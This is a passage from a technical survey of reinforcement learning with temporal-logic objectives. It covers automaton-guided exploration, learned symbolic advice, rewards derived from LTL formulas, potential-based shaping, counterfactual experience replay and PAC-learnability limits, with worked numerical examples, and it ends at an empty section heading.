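The bias can favour a shorter path over a better one. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kantaros and Wang, 2024), a longer version of this work, gives the example of a robot that has to leave a corridor by either of two exits. The bias favours the nearer exit, which is two moves away, even though each move towards it works with probability 0.7, so the chance that both work is 0.49. The other exit is four moves away, but every move towards it is certain to work.

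The bias does no permanent harm if it fades. Both δₑ and δ_b shrink to zero, and Q-learning converges to the optimal values if the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. The robot in the corridor can therefore learn to take the longer route if that earns more reward. Unlike the theorem for advised R-MAX, this argument covers random environments, but it guarantees the optimum only in the limit.

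Kantaros and Wang also give conditions under which the bias makes the agent more likely to reach the next automaton state in the fewest possible steps. These conditions depend on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know. They don't imply that the agent is more likely to complete the whole task, since the nearest automaton state may lead to a hard part of the task.

In the 2022 experiments, a robot moved around a 10 by 10 grid, and each move had a 70% chance of going in the intended direction. Of the three tasks, one was to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding 17 obstacles, and another was to patrol six places forever. On both of these tasks, ε-greedy exploration and two other standard methods earned no reward in 1,000 episodes. The biased agent began earning reward on the patrol task after a few tens of episodes.

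Kantaros and Wang compared three schedules for the bias on grids of up to 50 by 50. On a task of visiting several places while avoiding obstacles, the agents without bias still had a satisfaction probability near 0 after 100,000 episodes. The two milder schedules reached 0.58 and 0.71, but the most aggressive one failed, as it did on two other tasks on the largest grid. Kantaros and Wang suggest that it kept the agent too close to one promising path. On a fourth task, which the robot could complete in two ways, the aggressive schedule did best, with 0.8. On a 20 by 20 grid with the same task, the mildest schedule did poorly, perhaps because the bias faded before the agent had explored enough. The limit theorem is the same for all three schedules, so it can't be used to choose between them.

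A bias towards acceptance also tends to produce similar behaviour each time. In *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) present an algorithm that labels every part of a formula true, false or open at each time step. For F keyA ∧ F keyB, an agent that has only key A has made *F keyA* true, while *F keyB* and the conjunction remain open. To encourage variety, they suggest rewarding the agent only when it produces a combination of labels that its earlier behaviour did not. This would help find different solutions, but an agent that already had the best policy would stop being rewarded for it. They report no learning experiments, so there is no evidence yet on whether using this reward only temporarily would preserve the optimum. Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, also direct exploration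 through the reward, using a value function on an LDBA.

### Learning the advice from demonstrations

All of these methods need someone to write the formula. Skaisgiris, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Learning Symbolic Temporal Advice for Guiding Reinforcement Learning*, learn it from recorded episodes instead. Their program searches for the shortest formula that high-return episodes satisfy and low-return episodes violate, with one formula for each action. It turns each formula into an automaton and then weights the actions during exploration. The weight of action a is

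$$w(a)=\sum_i \begin{cases}\rho_i\,\gamma^{D_i} & \text{if automaton } i \text{ can still accept after } a,\\ 1-\rho_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

D_i is the number of transitions that automaton i would still need after the action, γ is a discount factor, and ρ_i is the confidence in formula i, set to its accuracy on held-out episodes. With a single formula, ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, an action that completes the advice gets weight 0.9, one that leaves a single transition gets 0.45, and one that makes the advice impossible to satisfy gets 0.1. The agent samples its exploratory actions in proportion to these weights.

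The formulas also affect greedy choices. The program multiplies a positive Q-value by 1 + ε·w(a) and divides a negative one by the same factor, since multiplying a negative value would lower the recommended action's value. These adjustments shrink as ε declines during training.

Skaisgiris and colleagues compared four agents in RockSample, where a rover explores a grid of rocks of unknown quality. Sampling a good rock earns 20 points, sampling a bad one loses 20, and leaving the grid earns 10. The rover can check a rock from a distance, but the reading is noisy. The tests covered 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 15 by 15 grids, using five maps and eight random seeds. The agent with temporal advice did best at every size, and advice learned on small maps also worked on larger ones. Its advantage was greatest on the larger maps, where plain Q-learning didn't reach the optimum.

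Two other kinds of advice did worse than no advice: "timeless" rules, which recommend an action based only on the current situation, and "persistent" rules, which recommend continuing an action for some time. Both had helped planning programs in earlier work, and Skaisgiris and colleagues call the result surprising. Evidently, even a bias that fades can leave an agent worse off at the end of a training run of ordinary length.

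The temporal formulas are odd. Under the formula for moving down, if the rover will eventually check a rock from a distance, then it should always move down. The researchers' handcrafted policy never checks rocks from a distance, so episodes that follow it satisfy this formula however the rover moves. Several of the other formulas also discourage distant checks in a roundabout way. A formula with high accuracy on held-out episodes separates good episodes from bad ones, but it may still be poor advice about the action it is meant to guide.

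It is unclear whether this method preserves the optimal policy, because ε falls to a minimum that need not be zero and Skaisgiris and colleagues give no convergence theorem. Nearly all of the learned formulas had 100% accuracy, so their confidence ρ is 1 and 1 − ρ is zero. An action that makes all the formulas impossible to satisfy could then have a weight at or near zero. Exploration would almost never choose it, and the advice would start to act like a constraint. The designer could avoid this by capping ρ below 1.

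### Evidence from deep networks

The advised R-MAX agent, both versions of the automaton-guided agent and the RockSample agent are all tabular, meaning they store a separate entry for each state or state-action pair. The optimality arguments depend on this because they require the agent to try every reachable move, or to try each one repeatedly. An agent that sees camera images rarely sees the same state twice, so it needs a neural network to generalise across states. The convergence proof for tabular Q-learning doesn't apply to such an agent.

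*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) adds advice to a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. The advice consists of timeless rules, and the paper leaves temporal logic to future work. Under one rule, the agent should pick up a key if it matches the door's colour and the agent isn't carrying anything. Such rules can still put subgoals in order because the state description records whether the agent is carrying a key. Without that record, a timeless rule would have the same memory problem as the agent in the corridor between the key and the door.

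During exploration, recommended actions get weight ρ and all others get 1 − ρ. In DoorKey, a grid world with five actions, ρ is 0.8. If the rules recommend one action, its probability is 0.8 / (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.5, compared with 0.2 under uniform exploration. When the agent acts greedily, the program also scales up the Q-values of recommended actions by an amount that depends on ε.

On 8 by 8 DoorKey maps with two or four keys, the advised agent earned more than twice the return of the ordinary deep Q-network. On 16 by 16 maps with one or two keys, it was the only agent to do acceptably well, but with four keys it did as poorly as the others. Checking the rules added at most 5% to training time. In tests on the 8 by 8 map with four keys, confidence values of 0.5 or less hurt performance. Values close to 1 also hurt it, because the rules came from simpler versions of the task and were not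 always right.

The bias in DoorKey never disappears, because ε stops falling at 0.3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the scaling factors are then 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24 for a recommended action and 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.06 for any other, so the agent would prefer a recommended action even if its estimated value were 14% lower. Veronese and colleagues argue that the declining bias leaves the long-term learning dynamics unaffected, but they don't prove it, and in their tests performance dropped significantly when the bias faded further and faster. In principle, a designer could remove the scaling after training and act on the learned values alone.

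*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) does let the bias fade to zero. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains the policy network directly and limits how much each update can change it. The first of its two methods multiplies the probability of each recommended action by up to 2, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. With five equally likely actions and one recommendation, a factor of 2 raises the recommended action's probability from 1/5 to 1/3. The second method leaves the sampling unchanged and adds a term to the training loss that favours policies closer to the rules, which are again timeless.

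Only the sampling method got close to the optimum on 16 by 16 DoorKey maps with four keys, where the deep Q-network had failed. But it trained for 100 million steps, while the DoorKey runs that Veronese and colleagues timed used at most 10 million. Incomplete rules also helped in WaterWorld, where the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in the right order. The hardest version required three sequences of two colours each, and the rules covered only one of them, but the agent with biased sampling still collected more reward than any other. The loss method didn't help there, because it mostly reinforces successes that the agent has already found.

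In an office task that required both coffee and mail, the rules covered only the coffee. The agent with biased sampling learned fastest at first, but its return levelled off slightly above 0.65, while the agent with the modified loss started more slowly and ended higher. Fading the bias to zero removes the rules from the final policy, but it doesn't necessarily undo behaviour the network learned under them. A tabular Q-learner that keeps exploring will eventually correct such behaviour, but a PPO agent has no comparable guarantee. Murari and colleagues also found that a small permanent bias tended to improve the final results on the hardest tasks, though it could slightly lower the return on the easiest office task.

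## How is a formula turned into reward, and does the reward ask for the same thing?

A formula that only guides exploration does not change the reward. If the formula is the task specification, a program has to derive the reward from it. The policy that earns the most reward should then also be the one most likely to satisfy the formula, but several natural-looking rewards do not meet this condition.

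### Paying for success and failure

The simplest scheme is Vaezipoor and colleagues' reward of +1 for satisfying the formula and −1 for violating it. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, get a similar reward by turning the formula's automaton into a reward machine. One of their examples is an agent in a Minecraft-like grid that has to collect wood and iron in any order and then use a factory:

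F(wood ∧ F factory) ∧ F(iron ∧ F factory).

If there is no discounting and every episode ends with the formula either true (reward +1) or false (reward −1), a policy that satisfies the formula with probability p has an expected return of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The policy with the highest expected return is therefore the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

If the reward is +1 for satisfying the formula, −1 for violating it and 0 for timing out with it undecided, a policy can earn a higher return while satisfying the formula less often. A policy that satisfies it in 60% of episodes and violates it in 40% has an average return of 0.2, while one that satisfies it in 30% and times out in the rest has an average return of 0.3. The designer can prevent this by dropping the −1 or by using LTLf, which counts the unfinished episodes as failures.

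Discounting can also change the order. Suppose the task is *F goal*, and one policy reaches the goal in 10 steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches it, while another always reaches it in 100 steps. The second has the higher satisfaction probability, but which one earns more depends on the discount factor γ:

| γ | 10 steps, probability 0.9 | 100 steps, probability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.81 | 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 |
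| 0.999 | 0.9 × 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.89 | 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90 |

The two policies have the same expected return when γ⁹⁰ = 0.9, or γ ≈ 0.9988. If the reliable policy took 1,000 steps instead of 100, γ would have to be above about 0.9999 for that policy to have the higher return. The designer would need to know how many steps the reliable policy takes before choosing γ, and usually doesn't.

### Rewarding a task that never ends

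With a formula such as *G F goal*, the agent never receives the +1 or −1. A natural alternative is to give a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state of the formula's Büchi automaton. But this reward depends on how often the agent visits those states, whereas the formula only requires that the visits never stop.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, illustrate the problem with a choice between two actions. After the safe action, the agent visits an accepting state every second step forever. After the risky action, it visits one at every step with probability α, and otherwise gets stuck and never visits any. The discounted returns are

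$$\text{safe: } \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad \text{risky: } \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}.$$

With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, the safe action earns about 50 and the risky one earns 60, so the agent accepts a 40% chance of failure in exchange for more frequent visits. It prefers the risky action whenever α > 1/(1 + γ). Raising γ towards 1 solved the problem for *F goal*, but here it makes the problem worse by lowering this threshold towards 1/2.

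An early reward scheme for LTL, by Sadigh and colleagues (2014), had this problem and another one. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) credit it as the first attempt to learn such tasks without a model of the environment. The scheme uses a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has a list of pairs (Bᵢ, Gᵢ) of sets of transitions. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run uses transitions in Bᵢ only finitely often and transitions in Gᵢ infinitely often. Each pair has its own reward function, which penalizes transitions in Bᵢ and gives a positive reward for those in Gᵢ. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for some pair, with a large enough penalty and γ close enough to 1, every policy with the highest return also satisfies it with probability 1.

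Hahn and colleagues disprove this with a two-by-two grid. The formula (F G g₀ ∨ F G g₁) ∧ G ¬b requires the agent to eventually stay on g₀ forever or on g₁ forever, and never to enter b. The agent starts in one corner, with g₀ and g₁ on the two adjacent squares and b on the opposite corner. It can rest or go, and going takes it to one of the two adjacent squares at random, which we'll assume are equally likely. The right policy is to go once and then rest, which always satisfies the formula.

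The automaton has one Rabin pair for g₀ and one for g₁. Under the reward for g₀, resting on g₁ earns no positive reward, so an agent that lands on g₁ goes again. It then has a 50% chance of returning to the start and a 50% chance of entering b. Its probability x of satisfying the formula is therefore given by x = 1/2 + (1/4)x, so x = 2/3. The reward for g₁ gives the same probability, with the two squares swapped. The designer has to choose a pair before the agent moves, but the right pair depends on where the agent lands.

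An LDBA avoids this early commitment. The agent moves once, sees where it has landed, and then jumps to the part of the automaton that checks for that square. Hahn and colleagues also change the environment to stop frequent visits from outweighing reliable ones. After each accepting transition, the run moves with probability 1 − ζ to a new final state, and only this state gives a reward. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the final state with probability 1, however rare those transitions are. In the example with two actions, the safe action now has value 1 and the risky one 0.6.

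A failing run can still reach the final state by chance. If it makes 20 accepting transitions and then no more, the probability is 1 − ζ²⁰, which is 0.88 for ζ = 0.9 but 0.02 for ζ = 0.999. Hahn and colleagues prove that in any finite MDP there is a threshold for ζ above which every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. Their bound on the threshold depends on how many accepting transitions a run can make before it settles into its long-run behaviour, and on the gap between the best policy and the next best, both of which are unknown when learning starts.

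The tests covered 21 small models, including the two-by-two grid, and a program with full access to each model confirmed the probabilities the agent had learned. One model had a branch that had accepting transitions all the way but ended in failure, and another that had none until it reached lasting success. In theory, any ζ between 0 and 1 is enough for this model, because one branch always succeeds. But when ζ was low, Q-learning rated the two branches equally good, and its estimate for the bad branch reached the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

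Rabin automata can still be used. According to *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022), a program can now convert a Rabin automaton into a Büchi automaton whose choices an agent can safely make as it goes, and then derive the reward from the Büchi automaton.

### Discounting visits instead of time

Voloshin and colleagues keep the reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state but discount only when a visit occurs. They call this eventual discounting. The value of a policy π is

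$$V_\gamma(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{N_i}\,\mathbf{1}\{q_i \text{ is accepting}\}\right],$$

where $q_i$ is the automaton state at step i and $N_i$ is the number of accepting visits before step i. A run with n visits earns 1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), and a run with infinitely many earns 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the safe and risky actions are worth 100 and 60. In the *F goal* example, the reliable policy is worth 100 and the faster one 90. The order now matches the satisfaction probabilities.

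The match isn't always exact, because failing runs can also visit accepting states. Let $O_\pi$ be the average number of such visits in the runs of π that fail. If $\pi_\gamma$ is the policy with the highest value, Voloshin and colleagues prove that

$$\sup_\pi P(\pi\models\varphi)-P(\pi_\gamma\models\varphi)\;\le\;2\log\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\right)\sup_\pi O_\pi .$$

Here P(π ⊨ φ) is the probability that π satisfies the formula φ. If no policy averages more than 5 accepting visits in its failing runs, the learned policy's satisfaction probability is within about 0.10 of the best possible for γ = 0.99, and within 0.01 for γ = 0.999. If the average can be 100, the bound for γ = 0.99 is about 2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

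In a finite MDP the bound is finite, since only finitely many deterministic policies matter. In a continuous environment, for any number n there may be a policy that completes the task n times and then fails, and then the bound is infinite. Voloshin and colleagues reply that a computer's finite precision allows only finitely many policies. That makes the bound finite, but possibly far too large to be useful.

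Eventual discounting does not reward speed. Visits 100 steps apart earn the same reward as visits 100,000 steps apart. If speed matters, the designer has to put it in the formula or add a separate reward for it.

The theory also assumes runs that never end, but Voloshin and colleagues train a policy network on rewards summed over T steps, which brings back some of the preference for frequent visits. In the earlier example with safe and risky actions, with γ = 0.99, the safe action gives about 10 visits and a return of 9.6 over 20 steps, while the risky one returns 0.6 × 18.2 = 10.9. Over 100 steps, the safe action has the higher return, 39.5 against 38.0. Training on short runs can therefore teach the wrong choice even though the theoretical objective is sound.

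Some derived rewards have a learning guarantee that does not exist for LTL over infinite traces in general. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove that an agent using reward machines, or an earlier LDBA-based reward with several discount factors, can get close to the best return with high probability from a number of samples it can calculate in advance. But the guarantee is about return, so the learned policy may still have a satisfaction probability well below the best.

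### Rewarding progress through the automaton

All of these rewards are sparse. On the key-and-door task, the agent earns nothing until it has found the key and then the door. The designer could add a bonus for reaching the key, but if every visit earned the bonus, the agent could keep stepping on and off the key's square instead of looking for the door.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a bonus to the reward for each step from s to s′:

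$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. Every policy's return then falls by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the optimal policies don't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. If episodes end, the potential of the final state has to be 0. Otherwise the agent keeps a leftover bonus that isn't part of the task's reward.

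Camacho and colleagues combine this kind of shaping with reward machines. Toro Icarte and colleagues' longer paper on reward machines describes how to compute the potentials automatically. Their method treats the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can trigger any transition in one step, and computes the best discounted return v from each machine state. States closer to completion have higher values, except the final state, where no reward is left to earn.

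Take the version of the key-door-nails task that ends at the door, with a reward of 1 for reaching the door and γ = 0.9. The value is 1 once the agent has the key and 0.9 before that, and it is 0 after either the door or a nail. With Φ = v, the rewards are:

| Step | Original reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress, before the key | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 | −0.09 |
| Reaching the key | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 | 0 |
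| No progress, after the key | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 | −0.10 |
| Reaching the door | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 | 0 |
| Nail, before the key | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 | −0.90 |
| Nail, after the key | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 | −1 |

The agent now gets feedback at every step. Delay brings a small penalty, a nail brings a large one, and progress brings none. If the agent reaches the key on its third step and the door on its sixth, the original return is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and the shaped return is about −0.31. The difference is 0.9, which is the potential of the starting state and is the same for every run.

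Toro Icarte and colleagues set Φ = −v and say that the minus sign encourages progress. The cancellation works for any potential, so the minus sign doesn't change the best policy. On this task, though, it makes the immediate feedback misleading. Waiting before reaching the key earns +0.09, reaching the key earns 0, and stepping on a nail before reaching the key earns +0.9.

The potentials do not depend on the environment. They are the same whether the key is 3 squares away or 300, and the penalty for delay is the same whichever way the agent moves, so the agent still has to find the key by exploring.

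### Shaping for infinite tasks

This way of computing potentials fails under eventual discounting, where steps between accepting visits do not reduce the return. An agent that could trigger any transition at will would earn 1/(1 − γ) from every state except a dead one, so these states would all have the same potential and progress between them would earn no bonus.

*Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, ICLR 2026) treats the LDBA as a Markov reward process, which has random transitions and rewards but no actions. A state's value then depends on how likely the automaton is to reach acceptance before a dead state. If the automaton has no dead state, the method adds an artificial one.

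The transition probabilities are unknown at the start. If the program estimated them only from observed frequencies, every value would be zero until the agent happened to reach an accepting state, leaving the agent without guidance when it most needs it. Bagatella and colleagues therefore start from a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities. On average, their prior gives equal probability to every transition the automaton allows from a state. The program updates this estimate by counting observed transitions, and a stronger prior makes the estimate change more slowly. They set the strength to 1,000 in grid worlds, which works like 1,000 imaginary observations from each state, and to 100,000 in continuous environments.

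The automaton for F(key ∧ X F door) ∧ G ¬nail shows how this produces a potential. From q0, the automaton can stay, move to q1 at the key, or die on a nail, each with probability 1/3. From q1, it can stay, move to q2 at the door, or die, again with probability 1/3 each. From the accepting state q2, it stays or dies with probability 1/2 each. With γ = 0.99, the values satisfy

- V(q2) = 1 + 0.99 × ½ × V(q2), so V(q2) ≈ 1.98
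- V(q1) = ⅓V(q1) + ⅓V(q2), so V(q1) ≈ 0.99
- V(q0) = ⅓V(q0) + ⅓V(q1), so V(q0) ≈ 0.50

The bonus for moving from automaton state q to q′ is γ(q′)V(q′) − V(q), where γ(q′) is γ if q′ is accepting and 1 otherwise. The bonus is therefore about +0.50 for reaching the key and about +0.97 for reaching the door. Reaching a nail gives −0.50 before the key and −0.99 after it. Waiting in q0 or q1 gives a bonus of zero.

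Bagatella and colleagues prove that an optimal policy under the shaped reward is also optimal under the original one if its accumulated discount shrinks to zero. This happens only if the policy keeps visiting accepting states forever, so the proof may not apply in a random environment where even the best policy sometimes fails. Suppose the agent has the key, and an attempt to reach the door succeeds forever with probability 0.005 and otherwise ends on a nail. Apart from a constant, the attempt is worth 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, while staying put forever is worth 0.99 because the potential of q1 never fades. The agent would therefore stay put, although only the attempt could satisfy the formula. In this example, shaping changes the choice only if the chance of success is below about 1%.

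In grid worlds, Bagatella and colleagues tested Q-learning on three kinds of task: staying inside a corridor to reach its far end, visiting zones in order, and repeating such a sequence forever while avoiding the centre of the room. They made the tasks harder by lengthening the corridor or adding and enlarging zones. The shaped agent did better than both an agent without shaping and one that earned bonuses for automaton states it had rarely visited, and its advantage grew with the difficulty.

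They also trained neural networks to control simulated robots. A robotic arm moved its gripper to a target without straying sideways and lined up three cubes. A two-legged runner called HalfCheetah moved through a sequence of positions and kept doing front flips. A four-legged robot walked down a narrow corridor and visited two zones in order. The results were noisier than in the grid worlds. The method did about as well as the best alternative on the easier tasks and tended to do better on the harder ones. The method can't help if random exploration never triggers a transition in the automaton, because the agent then never receives a bonus for progress.

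### Using one step to learn about every automaton state

Suppose an agent reaches the door before it has the key. An ordinary learner updates only its estimate for "at the door, without the key" and learns that going there didn't help. But the same movement would have completed the task if the agent had been carrying the key, and the program can calculate this because it has the whole automaton.

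Toro Icarte and colleagues use this in a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines. After a step from s to s′, the program calculates, for every machine state u, which machine state would have come next and what reward the agent would have received. It then gives the learner all of these experiences. With four machine states, one step in the environment provides four updates. The agent may therefore learn the way to the door before it first finds the key.

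Tabular Q-learning with this method still converges to an optimal policy under the usual condition of endless exploration. The invented experiences don't bias the estimates, because the chance of moving from s to s′ doesn't depend on the machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues contrast this with a hierarchical method that learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine, and can learn quickly but settle on a poor solution. In their coffee task, the hierarchical agent goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another one would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

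Voloshin and colleagues extend the idea to LDBAs by adding the automaton's jumps to the invented experiences. For methods that train a policy directly, they have to rebuild whole runs, because the value of an action depends on all the later automaton states. The extra experiences sped up learning in a grid world, a version of Pacman, and a continuous plane with coloured zones, but not in a task with a simulated car on a circular track. For the continuous tasks, Voloshin and colleagues judged the final policies by looking at their paths, because they could not calculate the probability of satisfying the formula.

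Some invented experiences are impossible. If the map deletes a key once the agent has collected it, the program may still create an experience in which the key is on the map but the automaton has already recorded it as collected. In a table, this is a separate, harmless entry, but a neural network generalises from it to real situations. Bagatella and colleagues suggest this is one reason the method did less well in their robot tasks than in their grid worlds.

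### Adding a formula to an existing reward

A designer may want to add a rule while keeping an agent's original reward. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020) do this with a "restraining bolt", named after a device that controls robots in *Star Wars*. The bolt is a separate component with its own sensors and LTLf formulas, and it gives the agent extra reward for satisfying the formulas. The agent sees the state of the bolt's automaton but doesn't need the bolt's sensors.

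A restraining bolt adds reward for satisfying a formula but doesn't block any actions, so unlike a shield, it works only if its reward is large enough compared with the other rewards available. In the earlier example where a wall made the detour around the nail longer, crossing the nail earned 988 and the detour earned 977. A bolt that adds 12 for finishing without touching a nail makes the detour the better choice, but a bolt that adds 10 does not.

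Reward can also depend on how strongly the agent satisfies a formula. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes real-valued measurements and deadlines, and assigns each run a robustness score that is positive if the run satisfies the formula with room to spare. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, warn against maximising the average score. A policy that scores 5 in a tenth of its runs and −0.1 in the rest averages 0.41, which is higher than the average of a policy that always scores 0.1, even though the first policy violates the formula in nine runs out of ten. They instead derive the reward from the acceptance condition of an automaton with a clock, and prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. In their simulations, this reward led to higher satisfaction rates and higher robustness scores than rewards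 based on robustness.

### Replacing the automaton with a predictor or a loss

Two methods from 2026 use the formula in training without rewarding the agent for each step of progress through an automaton. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) trains one network to predict from the history so far whether the agent will satisfy the specification. A second network chooses actions using the environment state and the predictor's internal features, which replace the automaton state. The program still has to check completed runs against the specification to label them as successes or failures for training the predictor.

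On a task for a simulated four-legged robot, this method reached an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 for CyclER, which shapes the reward using cycles through the automaton, and 0.057 for the counterfactual method of Voloshin and colleagues. However, this method learned the most slowly. A simple classifier could recover the true automaton state from the predictor's features with over 99% accuracy, so the predictor had evidently learned much of what an automaton records.

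Brozovich and colleagues also tested a task in which the agent has to complete one errand n times and then another errand n times, which no finite automaton can express in full. Their agent reached n = 9 in four of five training runs and stayed at n = 1 in the fifth. CyclER, with an automaton that could count only to 15, reached n = 2.

Their proof that the features can replace the automaton assumes that different automaton states lead to clearly different chances of success. At the start of training, an agent that never succeeds has zero chance of success from every state, so nothing pushes the features to separate the states. To make rare successes count for more, Brozovich and colleagues weight each run by exp(βR), where R is its reward and β is 10. In a random environment, this could make the agent prefer a gamble. One guaranteed completion has weight e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, while a 1% chance of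 two completions has an average weight of about 4.9 million.

Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, put the formula into the training loss. Their agents learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes, using transformers that predict the next item in a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The loss is

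$$L=\alpha L_\varphi+(1-\alpha)L_D,$$

where $L_D$ measures how badly the model predicts the recorded data, and $L_\varphi$ is the negative logarithm of the estimated probability that a sequence generated by the model satisfies the formula. A differentiable version of the formula's automaton allows training to reduce $L_\varphi$ directly.

Ansarifard and colleagues tested two kinds of transformer on a grid with bombs, using the formulas *G ¬bomb* and *G ¬bomb ∧ F goal*. The Decision Transformer always hit a bomb without the logic term, and still did with α = 0.4 or less. With α = 0.6, it avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, and with α = 0.8 it satisfied both formulas every time. The Trajectory Transformer improved much less, from 35% to 50% satisfaction on the first formula and from 2% to 5% on the second. They don't explain the difference. One possible weakness is that the loss scores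 sequences of states and actions that the model itself predicts, so the model can reduce the loss by predicting that a dangerous move will turn out safely instead of learning to avoid it.

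## When can an agent be guaranteed to learn what a formula asks?

Even if the reward matches the formula exactly, the agent can train for only a limited number of steps, so a designer would like to know beforehand how many are enough to get close to the best policy. Yang and colleagues proved that for most formulas no such number exists. An algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy in every environment only if some fixed number of initial steps always determines whether a trace satisfies the formula. "Reach the key within 100 steps" meets this condition, but *F key* and *G ¬nail* do not.

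### The guarantee

The guarantee is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The designer chooses two small numbers, ε and δ, and a training run must have at least a 1 − δ chance of producing a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. For example, if the best policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, and the designer chooses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, then a training run must have at least a 95% chance of producing a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.8 or more.

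The algorithm has to achieve this in every environment with finitely many states, after a number of steps N that depends only on ε, δ, and the numbers of states and actions. N can't depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them. Yang and colleagues also require N to be at most polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for ordinary discounted reward.

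### Which formulas a finite trace can decide

Manna and Pnueli (1987) sorted LTL formulas into seven classes, which differ in how much a finite beginning of a trace can reveal:

| Class | What characterises it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | A fixed number of steps decides every trace | *key ∧ X key* |
| Guarantee | Every satisfying trace has a good prefix | *F goal* |
| Safety | Every violating trace has a bad prefix | *G ¬nail* |
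| Obligation | Combines guarantee and safety formulas | *F goal ∧ G ¬nail* |
| Persistence | Something must eventually stay true forever | *F G up* |
| Recurrence | Something must happen infinitely often | *G F goal* |
| Reactivity | Combines persistence and recurrence formulas | *G F goal ∧ F G up* |

A formula is finitary exactly when it is both a guarantee formula and a safety formula. Finitary formulas can express any task with a deadline, although plain LTL does so clumsily. For example, "reach the goal within two steps" is *goal ∨ X goal ∨ X X goal*, and a deadline of 100 steps needs 101 such terms.

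### Two environments that look the same

The proof uses a pair of environments, each with a start state, a goal and a pit. The agent has two actions, a₁ and a₂. In one environment, a₁ moves the agent from the start to the goal with probability p, and a₂ moves it from the start to the pit with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays at the start. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent can't leave the goal or the pit.

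Take the formula *F goal*. Always choosing the right action satisfies it with probability 1, however small p is, because the agent has unlimited time. Always choosing the wrong action satisfies it with probability 0. But until the agent leaves the start, the two environments look identical. The probability that it leaves at least once in N attempts is at most

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If p is one in a million and N is 10,000, this probability is about 1%. In the other 99% of training runs, the agent learns nothing about which action is right. Ten million attempts would almost certainly be enough for this p, but if p were one in a billion, they would again give a probability of about 1%.

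The agent can't escape the problem by mixing its actions. Yang and colleagues show that any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. A policy that picks at random gets 1/2 in both, and no policy can be within ε < 1/2 of the best in both. It follows that any algorithm with the guarantee needs at least

$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

steps. For δ = 0.1, that means 16 steps if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no N is large enough for every environment. The bound holds even for an algorithm that can test any action in any state without having to travel there.

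The same pair of environments defeats *G ¬pit*. The right action avoids the pit forever, and the wrong one eventually leads into it.

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) had already given a similar example for one safety formula. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary. Each such formula has an infinite trace whose outcome a later event could always reverse. For *F goal*, this trace never reaches the goal, and for *G F goal*, it stays at the goal forever. Yang and colleagues choose the propositions in the two environments so that waiting at the start produces this trace. One exit then leads to satisfaction and the other to violation, which makes the formula as hard to learn as *F goal*.

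### What the experiments add

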